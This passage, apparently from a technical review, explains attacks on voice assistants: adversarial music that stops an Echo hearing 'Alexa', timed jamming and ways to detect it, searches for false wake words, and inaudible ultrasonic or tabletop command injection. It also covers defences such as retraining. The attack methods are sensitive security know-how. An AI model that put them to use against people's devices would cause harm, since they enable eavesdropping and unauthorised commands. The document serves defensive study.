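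recorded[n] = r[0]·x[n] + r[1]·x[n−1] + r[2]·x[n−2] + …

Li and colleagues calculated r with the image-source method, which treats each wall as a mirror and replaces each reflection with an imaginary loudspeaker behind the wall. They varied the room size, source position and echo time, and looked for music that worked well on average across all the simulated rooms. Other researchers had already used this approach, called expectation over transformations, to make objects that fool image classifiers from many angles. Music made without the room simulation did not work on the Echo, although the team gives no figures for that test.

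The team based the simulated rooms on the distances and angles at which they would later test the Echo, so the results don't show how well the music would work in a very different room. The simulation formula also applies the same reflections to the voice and the music, as if both came from the same spot, but in the tests the person and the loudspeaker were in different places.

### The complete objective

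Putting these parts together, the team looked for notes θ that

maximise the average over t, x and y of [ L( f( t(x + m(θ)) ), y ) − α · M(x, m(θ)) ]

- θ is the list of pitches and volumes, and m(θ) is the music that the synthesiser makes from it.
- x, y and L are the recording, its correct label and the loss, as in the first section.
- t adds the reflections of one simulated room.
- f is the surrogate detector.
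- M is the masking penalty, and α sets how much it counts against the success of the attack.

The average is over many recordings, but θ is the same for all of them, so the attacker composes the music once and can play it to people whose voices were not in the training set. This is harder than altering one known recording, because the same notes have to interfere with every way of saying "Alexa".

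Some of the recordings don't contain the wake word. For these, the loss L grows when the detector wrongly responds, so the objective rewards false activations as well as missed detections. Both kinds of error lower the reported F1 score.

### Tests on a real Echo

The team tested the music in one home, playing it on a 2018 MacBook Pro while a man and a woman each said "Alexa" five times in every arrangement. They varied the distance from the laptop to the Echo, the distance from the person to the Echo, the angle between the two, and the volume of the music. The voices averaged 70 dBA and the room itself was very quiet, at 20 dBA. Adding up the results for all positions of the speaker gives the number of calls, out of 90, that the Echo answered:

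| Laptop to Echo | Music at 70 dBA | 60 dBA | 50 dBA | 40 dBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 feet | 0 | 0 | 15 | 33 |
| 6.2 feet | 6 | 10 | 22 | 35 |
| 7.7 feet | 14 | 17 | 25 | 39 |

The Echo detected its name more often when the laptop was further away or the music was turned down, but even quiet music was surprisingly effective. At 40 dBA, the music was 30 decibels below the voice, so its sound waves were about a thirtieth as strong, yet the Echo still missed 163 of 270 calls. The team reports that the music had no effect below 40 dBA, which would be an abrupt drop.

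The position of the speaker mattered less. The Echo answered 82 of 360 calls from 4.2 feet away and 59 from 10.2 feet. Its seven microphones are supposed to help it separate sounds from different directions, but they gave it only a small advantage. It answered 58 of 360 calls when the voice and music came from the same direction and 83 when they came from opposite sides.

Any loud sound can cover a voice, so the team needed to show that the choice of notes made the difference. They repeated the test with other sounds from 7.7 feet away at 70 dBA:

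| Sound | Calls answered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial music | 14 |
| Random melodies from the same synthesiser | 89 |
| Random single notes from the same synthesiser | 86 |
| Popular guitar pieces from YouTube | 89 |

The most useful comparison is with the random melodies, which the team added after a reviewer pointed out that the plucked sound itself might be disrupting the detector. Random notes with the same timbre hardly affected the Echo, so the optimisation must account for nearly all of the effect.

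Amazon's training methods may explain why ordinary music had so little effect. *Data Augmentation for Robust Keyword Spotting under Playback Interference* (2018) describes mixing music and television sound into the training recordings, which reduced missed detections by about 30–45% at a given rate of false activations. This training prepares a detector much better for typical music than for notes chosen to defeat it.

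Timing mattered most. The Echo answered all 90 calls when the music began one second after the wake word, because the word was already over, and none when the music began one second before it. When the music played in a continuous loop, the Echo answered 4 of 90 calls, so an attacker can leave it running. The loop test used the same distance and volume as the test in which the Echo answered 14 calls, and the paper does not explain the difference. The results evidently varied by several calls between sessions.

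Each arrangement had only ten calls. If the Echo answered none of them, its true response rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The totals are more reliable, but they all come from two voices, one home and one type of loudspeaker. The team also tried two other loudspeakers but reported only the results from the MacBook, which performed best. The gap between 14 and 89 calls is still unlikely to be due to chance, but these results don't show how well the music would work in another home.

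A limited search of the research literature found no retest on newer Echo devices. Amazon has changed its chips and its assistant since 2019, so the results may not apply to an Echo sold today. A retest should be fairly easy because Li and colleagues released their code and demonstration videos.

### The reported F1 score

The paper's main result is that the music reduced the Echo's F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0% in a summary test of 100 calls. The surrogate's score fell from 93.4% to 11.0% in the same kind of test, and from 95.5% to 11.7% on 4,000 digital clips.

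These scores do not fit the team's statement that false positives were "relatively uncommon". Under attack, the Echo had a recall of 0.10, or 10 correct responses to 100 calls, and a precision of 0.11. Ten correct activations at that precision imply about 91 activations in total, of which about 81 were false.

The figures without music look odd too. A precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.92 imply about seven false activations for every 92 correct ones, which would be a lot for a commercial speaker in a quiet room. The paper does not explain what other sounds the team played to the Echo in this test, or how they counted its responses to them. The reported F1 of 11.0% is also slightly wrong, since a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.10 give 10.5%.

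The number of false activations turns out to make little difference to the main finding. With 10 correct responses and 90 misses, F1 would be:

| False activations | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 67% | 17.4% |
| 81 | 11% | 10.5% |

The score is very low in every case because the Echo missed 90% of the calls. The evidence that the music stops an Echo from hearing its name therefore still holds, but the exact F1 score is unreliable, and the counts of answered calls are a better measure.

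If the false activations were real, the music would be waking the Echo eight times for every correct response. This could make it send private conversations to Amazon, which is a different harm from failing to respond. One reviewer suspected that the team had set out to cause both false activations and missed detections, and decided to emphasise missed detections only after seeing the results. The objective is consistent with that suspicion, since it rewards both types of error.

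### How much harm a silent assistant does

The same reviewer called denial of service a rather "low-stakes" attack, because it cannot expose private information or carry out commands. Another thought its potential for real attacks was relatively small. They are probably right about most uses of a smart speaker. Somebody who can't set a kitchen timer by voice will notice at once and can turn off the music or use a phone. An attacker who can put a loudspeaker in the room could often unplug the device instead.

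The harm is greater where the user has no good alternative to speaking, because noticing the failure would not help them much. Li and colleagues mention drivers, who may be distracted when a car's assistant stops responding. A driver who then reaches for the touchscreen has to look away from the road. A person who has fallen and can't reach a phone may depend on the assistant to call for help, as may someone who uses it to raise an alarm during a break-in. People who can't easily use their hands could lose control of the lights, the heating or the front door.

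The experiments do not show that the music would work in such situations. A car, for instance, is noisier than a room at 20 dBA, and its assistant may subtract whatever the car's loudspeakers are playing. In the tests, the music always came from a separate device.

Silencing an assistant can also be one step in a larger attack. Cheng, Bagci and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Reactive Acoustic Jamming for Personal Voice Assistants* that an attacker could block the real assistant and have another device respond in its place. The user would think the assistant was working normally, while the attacker's device picked up the request and controlled how it was handled.

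### Jamming without a model of the detector

Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to protect people from other people's assistants. They proposed a device that listens for the beginning of a wake word and immediately plays a noise over the rest, so that a nearby assistant doesn't start recording. They tested the noises on AlexaPi, a program that runs Alexa on a hobbyist's computer with an open-source wake-word detector.

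White noise over the last 60% of the word blocked detection of "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer" every time, even when the noise was 10 decibels quieter than the voice. Café noise had almost no effect on detection of "Alexa", either at that level or when it was as loud as the voice. The researchers had not designed any of these sounds for a particular detector. However, they used an older type of detector than the neural networks in commercial speakers, and fed it a digital mixture of noise and mostly synthetic speech, so a real Echo might detect its name more reliably.

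*Personal Voice Assistant wake word jamming*, a later paper from University College Cork (Sagi, Sankar and Roedig, 2024), found that a far shorter noise can reliably prevent an assistant from working if it is accurately timed. The signal lasts only 2 milliseconds, or 32 samples at 16,000 samples a second, and a person might hear it as a click, if at all.

These results weaken the case that on-device processing makes silencing possible. A jammer of this kind needs neither the detector's weights nor a surrogate, so keeping the model secret would not stop it. However, to time its noise well, it must recognise the wake word within a fraction of a second. The adversarial music avoids this requirement because it can play all the time, and it is less obtrusive than continuous white noise. Knowledge of the detector thus lets an attacker use a simpler and more discreet device, but an attacker who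 doesn't mind being noticed doesn't need that knowledge.

### Detecting a jammer

A jammed assistant normally behaves as if nobody had spoken, so the user cannot tell an attack from a fault. In *Detection of wake word jamming*, Sagi, Sankar and Roedig (2024) redesigned the detector so that it could report an attack. They argue that this is increasingly necessary because people are starting to use voice assistants in medicine and the military.

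An ordinary wake-word detector classifies audio as either wake word or no wake word. The Cork detector adds a third class for a wake word mixed with a jamming signal, which requires it to recognise the word despite the interference. The assistant could then respond to the user as well as give a warning, although it might have trouble understanding a request that the jammer also covers.

The researchers combined this classifier with two other measurements. One is short-time energy, the sum of the squared samples over a brief stretch of sound:

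E = x[1]² + x[2]² + … + x[N]²

A burst of noise in the middle of a word makes E rise suddenly, but only if E is measured over a short stretch of audio. A 2-millisecond click fills only a fifth of a 10-millisecond frame, so its energy is averaged with that of the speech around it.

The other measurement is the direction of arrival, which a device can calculate from the different times at which a sound reaches its microphones. EEJournal, an electronics magazine, puts the largest delay across an Echo Dot at about 200 microseconds, or roughly three samples at 16,000 samples a second. If part of the sound during a wake word comes from a different direction than the voice, there must be a second source. Many speakers already measure both energy and direction, so manufacturers could add the method to existing products.

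The Cork researchers report that the classifier separates the three kinds of sound accurately and that energy and direction improve it further. Their abstract gives no error rates, which matter because a detector that listens all day will pick up many wake words spoken over the sound of a radio or television. If it labels even a few per cent of them as attacks, users will soon ignore the warnings. Direction alone can't prevent these false alarms, because a harmless radio also plays from a fixed place away from the person speaking.

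The same group also tried to make the detector itself resist jamming. In *Adversarial training to prevent wake word jamming in Personal Voice Assistants* (2024), they added jammed wake words to the training recordings and found that this could defeat jamming attacks. This resembles Amazon's training with music and television, except that the added sounds come from deliberate attacks.

Music like that of Li and colleagues would be a harder test for both defences. An attacker who knows about the third answer can build a surrogate that includes it, then search for notes that make the detector choose "anything else". If the search succeeds, the assistant neither responds nor warns anyone. Energy and direction would be harder to disguise, because the music has to come from somewhere and overlap with the wake word. However, quiet, continuous music causes no sudden burst of energy and looks much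 like a radio playing in the room.

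## Ordinary words that wake voice assistants by mistake

Some ordinary words and phrases sound enough like a wake word to wake an assistant by mistake, so doing this may take no preparation, unlike stopping an Echo from detecting its wake word, which took specially composed music. In 2015, as Schönherr and colleagues recount, other researchers found that Google's assistant on a phone mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google", and they used this to give it unauthorised commands.

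Chen, Bai and colleagues (2021) automated the search for false wake words, which are words other than the wake word that activate a device, in *FakeWake*. They found 965 for eight smart speakers. They had only black-box access and used the light that comes on when a speaker wakes to detect activations, so their results show what an attacker can do without the detector's weights.

### Breeding false wake words

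Without scores or weights, the team could not compute a gradient. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round, then combines and alters them to make the next round:

1. The first round mixes the real wake word, words similar to it and random strings. Starting with random strings alone worked badly, because most of them woke nothing and few were left to build on.
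2. A speech program reads each candidate aloud ten times through a loudspeaker 20 centimetres from the device. A light sensor counts how often the device wakes.
3. The algorithm discards a candidate if another one both wakes the device more often and sounds less like the wake word.
4. The algorithm swaps parts between the surviving candidates and changes single letters. Crossing "alexa" with "olive", for example, gives "alive" and "olexa". The new candidates go back to step 2.

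If the algorithm only rewarded waking the device, it would end up with near copies of the wake word. Under the rule in step 3, a word that works 40% of the time survives as long as every word that works better also sounds more like "Alexa". For English, the distance between two words is

distance = (D + I + 2 × sum of dis(p, q)) / (m + n)

where m and n are the numbers of speech sounds in the two words. D and I count the sounds to delete and insert to turn one word into the other, and dis(p, q) rates each pair of substituted sounds from 0 (the same) to 1. As an invented example, take two words of six sounds each that differ in three vowels, with each pair of vowels rated 0.2. Their distance is 2 × 0.6 / 12, or 10%. The words that woke the Echo were on average 15% away from "Alexa", so most of them still resembled it.

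The English candidates are strings of letters and spaces, up to about one and a half times as long as the wake word. The team first tried building them from speech sounds, but these sounded so mechanical that even the real wake words, built the same way, did not wake the assistants. For Mandarin, the team described each of the four syllables by its opening consonant, its ending and its tone, and discarded combinations that don't exist in the language.

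| Speaker | Wake word | False wake words | Of these, woke it at least 8 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 127 | 73 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | Alexa | 130 | 85 |
| Google Nest Mini | Hey Google | 79 | 40 |
| Apple HomePod | Hey Siri | 52 | 24 |
| Baidu | xiǎo dù xiǎo dù | 63 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | xiǎo ài tóng xué | 108 | 79 |
| AliGenie | tiān māo jīng líng | 322 | 179 |
| Tencent | jiǔ sì èr líng | 84 | 35 |

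Just over half of the 965 words were reliable by this measure, while 210 worked no more than three times in ten. Few of the English words are ordinary ones. "Ileqsar" woke the Echo every time and "heay gugal" woke the Google speaker every time, but people are unlikely to say either by accident.

Chen and colleagues report that their search took four hours, compared with thirteen days of audio in the Bochum study. The four-hour figure is doubtful because AliGenie's 322 words alone needed 3,220 plays, which leaves about 4.5 seconds per play, even without counting candidates that failed. The search is probably still much faster than playing television.

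The words also work best in the conditions in which the algorithm selected them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reliable words mostly keep working when the surroundings change, which is true of the Google speaker but not of the Echo Dot, where added noise reduced their average success rate from 96% to 53%, and louder noise to 11%. Slowing the speech cut the rate for Siri from 94% to 3%. Switching from a male to a female synthetic voice cut the rate on the Echo from 96% to 65%.

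### Searches with television, dictionaries and network traffic

Schönherr and colleagues looked for accidental triggers in audio that a smart speaker might really encounter. They put eleven smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and played thirteen days of English audio from five television series, four news programmes and four speech collections. Light sensors recorded every activation. The team played everything twice because the same recording did not always produce the same result. They then replayed a ten-second excerpt around each suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers independently discarded every case in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

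The numbers of triggers left were:

| Wake word | Triggers in 13 days of audio | One trigger per |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 hours |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 13.6 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 34.7 hours |

The last column only approximates a false-activation rate, since some triggers worked only once or twice in ten replays. About three quarters of the Amazon and Google triggers worked at least four times in ten. A smart speaker in a home is also exposed to less speech than one in this test, which had somebody talking near it almost all day.

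Many of these triggers are everyday phrases. "A lesson" triggered "Alexa", "commuter" triggered "Computer" and "a city" triggered "Siri". In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, can trigger "Amazon". The Mandarin for "big brother", dàgē, often triggers "Echo". Sounds other than speech rarely triggered a speaker. Six hours of environmental noise triggered none, although a ringing phone and a car horn in two of the television series did cause activations.

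The main test found 544 triggers, including 24 on speakers set to Chinese or German. The preprint reports a public collection of more than 1,000 triggers, but the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), reports more than 350. The larger collection presumably included words from a separate test, in which the team played 50,000 dictionary words in ten synthetic voices and recorded 826 triggers.

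Mitev, Pazii and colleagues (2020), in *LeakyPick*, built a device for less than $40 that can check a home for gadgets sending out audio unexpectedly. It plays a word or noise, then looks for a change in each gadget's network traffic. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but not the number and size of the packets. One version raises an alarm when traffic stays above 23 kilobits a second for several seconds. Another uses a statistical test to compare packet sizes before and after the sound, and needs no prior knowledge of the gadget. In controlled tests, it detected 94% of audio transmissions and raised false alarms in 6% of cases where no audio was sent.

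The LeakyPick study is best known for its list of 89 unexpected wake words for an Echo Dot. The team found them by playing dictionary words with five or six speech sounds, plus some random words, and watching the Echo's light rather than its network traffic. In the final round, "mixer", "elixir" and "elector" each woke the device ten times out of ten, while the real wake word, in the same synthetic voice, woke it nine times. Some of the 89, such as "alexia" and "alexy", contain most of the wake word, and the Bochum reviewers would have discarded them. The team could not reproduce some of the others when a person spoke them, so the list overstates the risk from conversation.

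Each method misses things that another would catch:

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Playing media (Schönherr and colleagues) | Words and phrases that occur in real speech | Words that the chosen programmes don't contain |
| Playing dictionary words (Mitev and colleagues) | Rare words and names | Phrases such as "a lesson" |
| Watching traffic (Mitev and colleagues) | Uploads from any gadget, including one without a light | Very short uploads |
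| Genetic search (Chen and colleagues) | Invented words that sound unlike the wake word | How often people say anything similar |

When Xiaomi's speaker uploads a near miss with its light off, a light sensor would not detect the upload, but traffic monitoring could. However, LeakyPick's traffic alarm worked best when it required five seconds of continuous traffic. An Echo stops sending after one or two seconds if the cloud rejects the wake word, so with that setting LeakyPick would probably miss many of the false activations that second-stage verification cuts short. Light sensors can instead overcount, because an Echo's light comes on before the cloud accepts or rejects the wake word. The counts for FakeWake and the dictionary test therefore probably include words that the cloud would have rejected.

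None of the methods can show that all of a detector's false wake words have been found. The results also come from software from 2019 to 2021, and Schönherr and colleagues warn that updates to the models would change their findings.

### Which sounds decide

To find out what the false wake words had in common, Chen and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict which words would wake each speaker. It consists of many small decision trees, and it classified between 86% and 95% of words correctly, depending on the speaker. They then divided each prediction among the sounds in the word using SHAP values, a method of attributing a model's output to its inputs:

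prediction = average prediction + contribution of sound 1 + contribution of sound 2 + …

The team called a sound decisive if it was among the largest contributors that together made up 80% of the positive total. For "Alexa", most of the contribution came from "ks", the sound of the letter x. About 86% of the false wake words for the Echo contained its most important decisive sound. AliGenie relied heavily on the "ian" in "tiān", so an attacker can change almost everything else. It had by far the most false wake words. With only eight smart speakers tested, though, the link between few decisive sounds and many false wake words is suggestive at best.

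The tree model is also an approximation, and some words without "ks" contradict its simplest reading. In tests by Mitev and colleagues, "Alissa" woke an Echo Dot every time and "letter" woke it six times in ten. The detector evidently accepts several kinds of partial match, and "ks" is only one part of the most common kind.

Schönherr and colleagues' dictionary test provides separate evidence. They looked for a formula that would place the words that woke a speaker closest to its wake word:

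distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

Here S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted sounds, and N is the total number of sounds. The team also gave each sound its own weight, so that replacing one vowel with another adds less to the distance than replacing it with a consonant. The best fit put s at 1.46, d at 1.30 and i at 0.24. The detectors were therefore much more tolerant of extra sounds than of missing or wrong ones. For "Alexa", 24 of the 100 words that this formula placed closest woke the speaker, compared with 9 when every change had the same weight. But only 255 of the 826 triggers fitted this type of formula well enough for the team to use them, so similarity in pronunciation is only part of the explanation.

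Training probably accounts for much of the rest. A detector learns from recordings of the wake word and of other speech, and training penalises only the mistakes it makes on those recordings. If hardly any of the other speech contains "ks" between two vowels, a network that responds to "ks" and gives little weight to the first syllable makes almost no mistakes, so training doesn't correct it. The test set usually comes from the same kind of speech, so testing doesn't reveal the problem either. An always-on detector is also small, which makes it even more likely to rely on whichever sounds separate the recordings with the least computation.

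### Accidents and attacks

An Echo can wake without an attack, for example when someone on television says "a lesson". The harm is that it may then record whatever people say next. The recording goes to Amazon, not to a stranger, so an attacker gains little from causing such accidents at random. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 report of an Echo that woke by mistake and sent a family's private conversation to one of their contacts.

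An attacker normally wants the assistant to do something, such as unlock a door, which requires a command as well as a wake word. The simplest method is to play a recording of somebody saying "Alexa, unlock the door". Replacing "Alexa" with a word that wakes the assistant by mistake helps only if people in the room would react to "Alexa" but not to the substitute.

Chen and colleagues asked 33 volunteers to rate how different the words sounded from the real wake word, from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar). The average ratings were mostly above 3, and above 4 for Xiaomi, but about 3 for the Echo. For each speaker, the volunteers rated only the twenty words that the team's own formula scored as most different. They also compared the words deliberately, whereas a person watching a video would not be listening for them. Words that sounded less like the wake word also tended to seem less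 common, so a word that nobody recognises as "Alexa" may still attract attention because it is strange.

Ordinary phrases may therefore be more useful to an attacker than invented words. Schönherr and colleagues searched transcripts of dinner parties for likely triggers with their formula, then played those phrases in synthetic voices. "Fresh parmesan" woke the speaker whose wake word was set to "Amazon", and "my cereal" woke Siri. Either phrase would pass unnoticed in a cooking video. The rest of the attack is harder to hide, because the speaker lights up and often answers aloud, and the command must still be audible unless the attacker disguises it by other means (a later section covers sounds that people don't notice at all).

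On many speakers the cloud check would probably also reject some of these words, so fewer than 965 could support an attack.

FakeWake provides mixed evidence that on-device models are easier to attack. The team needed a speaker they could test as often as they liked, which any customer can buy, and they could see the local detector's decisions from the speaker's light. They did not need the model's weights, so protecting the stored weights would not have stopped this search. They thought extracting a copy of the model was unpromising, because recent methods produced copies that agreed with commercial online models only about 70% of the time.

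### Training on the words that fool a detector

Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies, one of which is to have a larger model recheck any sound containing a decisive part, such as "ks". This adds little to existing products, because the real "Alexa" also contains "ks" and Amazon already rechecks everything its small detector accepts.

The other remedy is to retrain the detector with false wake words labelled as ordinary speech. The team could not retrain Amazon's or Apple's models, so they used Precise, an open-source detector from the voice-assistant project Mycroft. They trained it on five wake words, found the words it wrongly accepted in a list of 498, and trained it again with those included. Finally, they played it 49,822 other words:

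| Wake word | Words wrongly accepted, before | After | Missed detections, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 22.89% | 0.25% | 6.85% | 5.48% |
| Computer | 10.04% | 0.02% | 5.00% | 0.00% |
| Athena | 17.67% | 1.18% | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| Hi Xiaowen | 11.65% | 0.20% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| Hi Mia | 5.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

After retraining, the detector rejected far more words without missing the real wake word more often. The apparent drop in misses means very little. The percentages for "Alexa" correspond to 5 misses in 73 recordings before retraining and 4 after, and the difference for "Computer" is one recording in 20. Tests this small could also hide a modest increase in misses.

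The original detector was also weak. Before retraining, its "Alexa" version accepted more than 11,000 of the 49,822 words, whereas Schönherr and colleagues recorded 826 triggers from 50,000 words across all the commercial speakers they tested. The original "Alexa" detector was trained on only 296 recordings of the wake word and 399 of other sounds. A company that has already trained its detector on thousands of hours of speech would probably gain less from retraining.

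Wang and colleagues had more data and measured the cost more carefully. They made the imitations of confusing phrases mentioned in the first section in three ways:

- They cut single syllables out of real recordings and joined them in the wrong combinations.
- They synthesised confusing phrases with about 7,000 different voices.
- They replaced 40–60% of each genuine wake phrase with noise and labelled the result as ordinary speech.

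The table gives missed detections at one false activation an hour on ordinary speech, and at twenty an hour with real confusing phrases added:

| Added to the training data | Missed, ordinary speech | Missed, with confusing phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.417% | 68.60% |
| Joined syllables | 1.67% | 46.05% |
| Synthetic speech | 1.37% | 38.54% |
| Partly masked phrases | 0.334% | 63.63% |
| All three | 3.29% | 16.87% |
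| All three, with domain embedding | 0.523% | 9.81% |

Adding all the imitations made the detector miss nearly eight times as many wake words in ordinary speech, partly because it could learn to separate real recordings from artificial ones, which doesn't help in everyday use. Domain embedding reduced the increase in misses. A separate network, trained to recognise whether a recording is real, synthetic or joined together, passes its description of the recording to the detector, which can then take the difference into account. With domain embedding, the miss rate on ordinary speech rose only from 0.417% to 0.523%, or roughly two more misses in a test with about 2,000 wake phrases.

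The confusing phrases in the test followed the same twelve patterns as the synthetic phrases in the training data, so Wang and colleagues showed that a detector can learn to reject confusions its makers anticipated. Chen and colleagues' test with unseen dictionary words is better evidence that retraining prevents other confusions too, though their detector was weaker. Neither team searched again for false wake words after retraining its detector, so it is unclear how many a determined attacker could still find.

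Choosing a better wake word can also help before any training begins. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, since "Hey Cortana" had fewer dictionary triggers (38) than "Cortana" (45). But the short "Echo" had only 23, so how much a wake word differs from common words appears to matter at least as much as its length.

### What happens to the recordings

In surveys that Chen and colleagues cite, half of the users woke their assistant by mistake once a week. Employees transcribed and checked some of the resulting recordings, according to *When speech assistants listen even though they shouldn't*, an article from the German security research centre CASA. News reports in 2019 revealed this practice at several companies. Mitev and colleagues write that contractors told reporters they had heard drug deals, domestic violence and private conversations, and that many of the recordings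 came from false activations. Several companies then paused the reviews.

In 2020, Amazon and Google let customers choose whether to keep recordings for 3 or 18 months. Apple kept them for up to 24 months under a random identifier. Of the four companies that Schönherr and colleagues asked, only Apple did not let users listen to their recordings. Amazon and Google, but not Microsoft, also listed activations that the cloud had rejected, so their customers could find out that a device had woken by mistake.

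Apple and Google both later settled lawsuits over false activations. In *Lopez v. Apple*, owners of Siri devices alleged that Apple had recorded their private conversations without permission and disclosed them to third parties. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a proposed settlement filed on December 31, 2024. Owners could claim up to $20 each for at most five devices. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar complaints about its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Because both cases settled, no trial established how often the devices had woken by mistake or what the companies had done with the recordings.

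On-device speech recognition could reduce this harm. Schönherr and colleagues propose a speaker that transcribes speech locally after it detects the wake word, and contacts the cloud only if the transcript contains a request. It would first upload just the wake word, and send the request only if the cloud confirmed the detection. If "a lesson" woke the speaker by mistake, the conversation that followed would stay in the house unless part of it sounded like a request.

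## Waking a device with sound its owner does not notice

A false wake word has to be audible, so people in the room may notice it. An attacker can avoid this by sending the real wake word as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) woke Siri, Alexa and other assistants this way, and later researchers sent the ultrasound through tabletops. Attackers can also play an audible command when nobody is around to hear it, even through the target's own loudspeaker.

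### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Human hearing ends at about 20 kHz, or 20,000 vibrations a second. Phones filter out higher frequencies before they digitise a sound, so ultrasound should never reach the detector. But the sound passes through the microphone and its amplifier before it reaches the filter, and these parts are not perfectly linear: doubling the input does not exactly double the output. Zhang and colleagues model this as

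output = A × s + B × s²

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. The first term only makes the sound louder or quieter, while the squared term creates new frequencies. If s is the sum of two tones, cos a + cos b, its square is

(cos a + cos b)² = 1 + ½cos 2a + ½cos 2b + cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)

Suppose the tones are at 30 and 31 kHz. The squared signal then contains tones at 60, 61 and 62 kHz, and one at their difference, 1 kHz. The filter removes the ultrasound and leaves the 1 kHz tone, which was never in the air.

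To send speech, the attacker varies the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, in step with the speech signal v. The low-frequency part of the square is then proportional to

½ + v + ½v²

The constant is silent, v is the speech, and ½v² is distortion. If v is a 400 Hz tone, for example, v² adds a tone at 800 Hz. Zhang and colleagues measured such extra tones on a tablet, and speech recognition failed when they were stronger than the original. Even in a successful attack, the speech is somewhat distorted. On a standard measure of distortion, the word "Hey" scored 7.6 when sent as ultrasound and 3.1 when played normally. Speech recognition usually works at scores below 8.

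### Range through the air

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models of phone, computer, smart speaker and car. An ultrasonic wake word activated every assistant that used a wake word, with a maximum distance ranging from 2 cm for an iPhone 6 Plus to 165 cm for an Amazon Echo. This distance depended mainly on the microphone and its circuits. It varied from 2 to 110 cm among iPhones all running Siri, but differed by only 1 cm between two identical iPhones.

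The wake word was also more robust than the command after it. With street noise playing, an Apple Watch recognised "Hey Siri" in 90% of trials, but "turn on airplane mode" in only 30%. The wake word is shorter, so noise has less to damage, and companies train their systems specifically to recognise it.

In a parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal of Princeton got commands through to an Android phone from 3 metres every time and to an Echo from 2 metres in 80% of attempts. Extending the range is difficult because loudspeakers, like microphones, are nonlinear, so at higher volume the loudspeaker itself converts some of the ultrasound into audible speech. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that an array of loudspeakers extended the range to 7.6 metres. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for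 Speech and Audio* (2023) explains that this method splits the signal so that each loudspeaker plays only a narrow band of frequencies. The differences between the frequencies in each band are very low, where human hearing is poor.

These attacks need a fairly clear path through the air, because objects block ultrasound.

### Range through a tabletop

In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for a clear path by sending the ultrasound through the table a phone was lying on. A small transmitter attached to the underside makes the tabletop vibrate. The vibrations pass into the air near the phone, and its microphone converts them into speech as before.

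A solid surface distorts the signal through dispersion: different frequencies travel at different speeds. In the formula that Liu and colleagues use for a thin plate, speed grows with the square root of frequency. If, for example, a 20 kHz vibration crossed a table at 1,000 metres a second, a 25 kHz vibration would travel at about 1,118 metres a second and arrive roughly a tenth of a millisecond earlier after one metre. That is about two full vibrations at 20 kHz, so the parts of the signal would no longer line up as they did at the transmitter. The effect depends on the table's material and thickness, which an attacker rarely knows.

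Liu and colleagues trained a speech generator on recordings of sound that had passed through different materials. It produces the wake phrase in an imitation of the owner's voice, with a distortion opposite to the table's so that the two partly cancel. The training recordings included the materials used in the later tests, so it is unclear how well the method would work on an unfamiliar surface.

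Liu and colleagues tested six phones: an iPhone 12 and 13, a Samsung S6 and S24, a Huawei Mate X6 and a Google Pixel 3. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out a command, but the imitated voices came from only five people. SurfingAttack, an earlier attack through tabletops that does not correct for dispersion, had a median activation rate of at most 74%. The team suggests dispersion as the reason, but they compared two complete systems, which may differ in other ways.

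They also measured the distance at which half of the commands still worked:

| Surface | SUAD | SurfingAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 158 cm | 110 cm |
| Glass | 145 cm | 95 cm |
| Steel | 121 cm | 49 cm |
| Plastic | 127 cm | 55 cm |
| Fibreboard (MDF) | 113 cm | 45 cm |

The paper calls plastic the worst surface, but its figures are lowest for fibreboard, so the figures for individual materials may contain a mistake. Both attacks carried out every command at distances up to 55 cm. Objects on the table made little difference to either attack, but the larger they were, the more they blocked DolphinAttack. Noise had more effect. SUAD's success rate against an iPhone 13 at 50 cm fell from 100% to 82% as the team made the room louder.

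Several of these phones are much newer than DolphinAttack, so manufacturers had evidently not removed the weakness it exploited from all their microphones. However, the attacker must place a transmitter under the right table beforehand and have recordings of the owner's voice.

### Commands from an Echo's own loudspeaker

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made a third-generation Echo Dot obey synthetic speech commands played through its own loudspeaker, without ultrasound or a hidden transmitter. An attacker could start the playback remotely by getting the owner to open a malicious radio app for Alexa, or from a phone paired with the Echo, which required a short visit to the home.

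The Echo turns its own playback down when it detects the wake word, which made the rest of a long command too quiet to understand. The team also found a fault that kept the volume up. They scored each command out of ten in three positions, with success rates rounded up to the next tenth. These are the scores for one of the best synthetic voices:

| Played by the Echo itself | In the open | Near a wall | Among objects |
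|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Turn off the light" | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| "Call", with a phone number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same call, using the volume fault | 6 | 4 | 10 |

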